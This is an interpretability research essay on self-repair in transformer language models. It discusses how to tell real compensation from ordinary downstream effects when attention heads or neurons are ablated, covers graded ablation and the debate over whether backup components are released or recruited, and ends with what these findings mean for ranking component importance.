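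### Gaps without compensation

Early components often have a gap that repair does not cause. For example, replacing the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by about 1.2. The head works mainly through the Name Mover Heads' attention, so its direct effect should be small and its gap close to −1.2. Nearly all of that gap is ordinary indirect influence.

A negative gap like this is clearly not repair, but a positive gap need not be repair either. Suppose an early head contributes nothing directly to the correct token's logit, and a later head uses its output to decide which token to suppress. Ablating the early head weakens the suppression and raises the correct token's logit by 0.5. The direct effect is zero and the total effect is +0.5, so the gap is +0.5. Later components restoring half a logit would produce the same gap, but here the ablation removed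 no direct contribution for them to restore.

The first thing to check is whether the component's direct effect was large enough for later components to compensate for. If the gap is many times larger than the direct effect, or doesn't tend to be larger on prompts where the direct effect is larger, it more likely reflects the component's ordinary influence on later components than compensation. If the component is an early attention head, path patching from it into the queries, keys and values of later heads then shows which heads use its output, and through which of these inputs.

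Readings through the unembedding become less reliable further from the output, so they can miss a middle-layer head that compensates by feeding a later one. Ahmad and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring total effects. Their experiments can't show whether early layers compensate much, though, because they ablated only neurons past the middle of their models, and only later units can react.

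Alternatively, later components may be reacting to damage in general. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful. After tracing part of the effect to normalisation, they suspected that many other cases might also be side effects of pushing the model into a state that never occurs in training.

A good control for this is to ablate other components that do similar damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used matched sets of three heads, chosen on one group of prompts and tested on another. The known backups stood out only when the Name Mover Heads were missing, so they respond to the loss of particular heads. That experiment tested which heads respond, but the same control would work equally well for the size of the gap. If equally damaging random sets gave gaps just as large, the gap would be weak evidence about the component under study.

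### Compensation without a gap

When compensation and downstream breakage are equal in size, they cancel and leave no gap. Measuring each later component separately reveals both changes, and it helps to report the total of the increases and the total of the decreases as well as their sum. The measurements may need to be finer than whole layers, because neurons within one MLP can cancel in the same way.

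Even a full recovery of the logit doesn't show that the model has recovered everything the component supplied. When attention layer 20 of Chinchilla compensated for the loss of layer 18, it may also have replaced information that layer 18 normally supplies to later layers, or it may only have made up some of the missing logit. McGrath and colleagues note that their measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, and they suggest ablating several layers together to find out.

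Averaging the gap over prompts can also hide compensation if later components restore as much on some prompts as they lose on others. Plotting the gap for each prompt would reveal this, but some of the scatter would come from the replacement values rather than the prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues show how large that second source can be. One way to ablate a neuron in their true-or-false task is to give it its value from a randomly chosen statement. This barely changes the neuron if the statement is of the same kind as the original, but reverses its signal if the statement is of the opposite kind. On their scale, where the clean value is +1 and the value from the opposite statement is −1, a fair coin toss between the two would have a variance of 1. They measured variances of 1.35 to 2.48.

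Mean ablation has a milder version of this problem. On the IOI task, the average value fell outside the range between the two matched prompts for 8% of prompt pairs with head 9.9 and for 40% with head 9.6. Repeating the ablation with several replacements per prompt separates this noise from real differences between prompts.

Selection causes the opposite error, making compensation look larger than it is. If we measure the gap for 144 heads and report the largest, part of that gap is probably due to chance. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and measuring them on another removes this bias.

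### Release or recruitment

Even when a gap passes all these checks, researchers disagree about what produced it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the ablation only releases opposition that was already there, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant heads that the ablation activates.

#### Graded ablation

A complete ablation can't distinguish the two because it gives only two points, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal of the core neurons in their true-or-false task in steps. Let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's activations on a matched pair of statements, and Δ its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the statement under study. They set the neuron to

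a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here λ is the position on the scale already described, with the clean value at +1 and the midpoint at 0. For example, if the neuron's activation is 3 on the statement under study and 1 on its partner, then m is 2, Δ is −2, and λ = +½ sets the neuron to 2.5. Zeroing this neuron corresponds to λ = −2, well past its value on the partner statement.

At each dose they measured a later unit's contribution, E, as the fall in the margin when they gave the unit its activation on the partner statement. In the partner run, they moved the core neurons by the same amount in the opposite direction. They fit E with a straight line:

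E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core neurons favour neither answer, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to their signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on and so contributes less as the signal weakens. Counterweights appear in the gap as compensation, and relays appear as downstream breakage.

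The layer 27 neuron of Qwen2.5-7B mentioned earlier illustrates the law. On true statements its own term is −1.78 and γ is −1.16, so the law predicts contributions of −2.94 at λ = +1, −1.78 at 0 and −0.62 at −1. The measured contributions were −2.86 at λ = +1 and −0.50 at −1. The neuron opposes the correct verdict throughout this range, but much less at λ = −1, where the core signal is reversed.

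Of the 81 later units, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The researchers fitted the lines at λ = +1, 0 and −1, using the same slope for true and false statements but a separate own term for each, and then tested them at +½ and −½. The out-of-sample R² ranged from 0.65 in Mistral-7B to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B, where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing each unit's average over the two test doses.

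On the IOI task, the researchers moved the outputs of the Name Mover Heads 9.6 and 9.9 towards the values they take on a sentence with the two names exchanged. Ten heads come late enough to react, and the seven that followed the law all counteracted the change. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next head's. The slopes of 10.1 and 10.6 were indistinguishable from zero. The response of 11.10 was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers also moved 10.7, which suggests that 11.10 had been reacting mostly to 10.7.

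The main experiments cover one task and one answer position, and the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for units chosen in another way. The law applies only between λ = −1 and +1, which is treated as the natural range of activations, and the response levels off beyond it. At λ = −7, the line for the Qwen neuron predicts a contribution of +6.4 on true statements, but the measured value was +4.1. The IOI result also depends somewhat on the clean run. When the lines were refitted without it, two of the heads that can react no longer had reliable slopes, and one head that can't react appeared to have one.

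#### A line or a threshold

On the recruitment view, a backup should do little while the main component is working, even if the main component's signal weakens somewhat, and switch on when that component stops working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model. The proof constructs an example, so it shows that perfectly dormant backups are possible but not that any language model has them. The known IOI backups are not perfectly dormant, because together they contribute 0.57 logits before the ablation.

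The toy model shows how the predictions differ. Suppose A writes 2.0 on the clean prompt and −2.0 on its partner, so its output is zero at λ = 0. Head B writes 0.3 in the clean run and 0.9 when A's output is zero. The table gives B's output at each dose for two cases, one where B responds in proportion to the loss of A's signal and one where B is a switch that stays off until more than half of that signal is gone.

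| Dose λ | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B responds in proportion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| B is a switch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Straight line fitted to the switch at +1, 0 and −1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The line's out-of-sample R² for the switch is 0.64 at the two half doses, almost the same as the 0.65 for Mistral-7B. An R² of 0.65 therefore can't rule out switches, but the values of about 0.9 for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B make sharp switches unlikely to be common in those models.

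The pattern of errors gives better evidence for release. If we leave out each half dose in turn and refit the line to the other four doses, the line misses the switch by 43% of its range at +½ but by only 14% at −½. Ahmad and colleagues ran the same test on their units and found typical misses of 9.1% at +½ and 8.4% at −½. These errors are nearly equal, which suggests that few of their units have a threshold between the clean value and the point where the signal disappears. This isn't conclusive, because they tested only +½ in that interval.

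The straight line is also an approximation. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses about four times better than the line did, measured by squared error in units of the standard error. The researchers accept that their test shows a smooth response but not an exactly linear one. They add that including a quadratic term barely changes γ, but this is weak evidence that the curvature is small, because the doses are symmetric around zero. With equally precise measurements, the quadratic term would leave the slope exactly the same however curved the response was.

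#### One unit, two descriptions

Some units fit both accounts. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral-7B has an own term of +0.095 and a γ of −0.093. These almost cancel in the clean run, so the neuron contributes only 0.002 and looks dormant, but it contributes 0.095 when the core signal disappears. A researcher comparing the model before and after an ablation might call it a recruited backup, while Ahmad and colleagues classify it as a counterweight. A linear fit matched its response fairly closely at the fitted doses (R² = 0.90).

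A negative slope also doesn't mean that a unit opposes the right answer. If B in the table responds in proportion, its law is E = 0.9 − 0.6λ, so it is a counterweight even though it supports the right answer at every dose. The word "release" suits E, which writes against A in the clean run, better than it suits B, which never wrote against the answer and contributes more as A contributes less.

A more serious difficulty is that the graded experiment may not trigger a real backup. Exchanging the two names changes which name the Name Mover Heads write, but they still write a name. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads respond to something in the Name Mover Heads' output other than the "Mary" direction. If the backup heads detect whether an earlier head has already copied a name, that signal could survive the exchange, and the backup heads would stay off at every dose. This might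 explain why 10.1 and 10.6, two of the backup heads that most resemble Name Mover Heads, did not respond. Or they may have responded, but later suppression hid the effect, since the researchers measured total effects.

Other evidence fits both accounts equally well. In all four models, γ tended to be larger for units whose input weights aligned more closely with a core neuron's output (rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82). This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation, but a dormant backup would also need a connection to the component it replaces. In Mistral-7B, reversing both core neurons together changed the opposing units by more than the sum of the changes from reversing each one alone. A threshold could produce this, but Ahmad and colleagues attribute it to the other core neuron still carrying part of the signal when only one is reversed.

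The evidence so far favours release for most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, but recruitment remains possible for the IOI backups. They note that their results don't rule out units that have almost no connection to the core in the clean run and activate only under ablation. A better test for the IOI heads would reduce the Name Mover Heads' whole output to zero in small steps, with the normalisation scales fixed, and measure the backup heads at each step. Most of the steps should fall in the first half of the reduction, where a linear response and a threshold response would differ most.

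### Judging which components are important

Ranking components by total effect can miss those that write the answer, as it did with Name Mover Head 9.6, which ranked almost last. Ranking by direct effect can miss those that act through later components, such as S-inhibition head 8.6, which would look nearly irrelevant. Both heads belong to one of the best-studied circuits in the field.

A large direct effect can also overstate a head's importance. In the toy model, A has a direct effect of −2.0, but E always cancels half of what A writes. If B is a switch that turns on only when A fails, it doesn't respond to ordinary variation in A. Each extra logit that A writes then raises the output by 0.5, so A contributes 1.0 to the answer, and the total effect of −0.4 understates this. If B instead responds in proportion to changes in A, each extra logit from A raises the output by only 0.2, and A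 contributes 0.4, the same size as its total effect. The debate over release and recruitment therefore affects which number better measures what A normally does.

Rushing and Nanda raise the same problem for a head that has a high direct effect but whose loss the model repairs perfectly. One could call the head irrelevant, since the output is the same without it, or important but compensated for. I think the choice depends on the purpose of the analysis. The direct effect is the better guide to which heads write the answer, but finding which information the answer depends on requires total effects and path patching.

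The total effect is the right measure for predicting what happens when a single component is missing, but not when several are. Zeroing A in the toy model lowers the logit by 0.4, and zeroing B lowers it by 0.3. Zeroing both lowers it by 1.3, about 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, whether B is a switch or responds in proportion. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports the same ratio in GPT-2 small for ablating the Name Mover Heads and their eight backups together. Removing all these heads because each seemed dispensable would therefore do nearly twice the damage that their individual effects predict.
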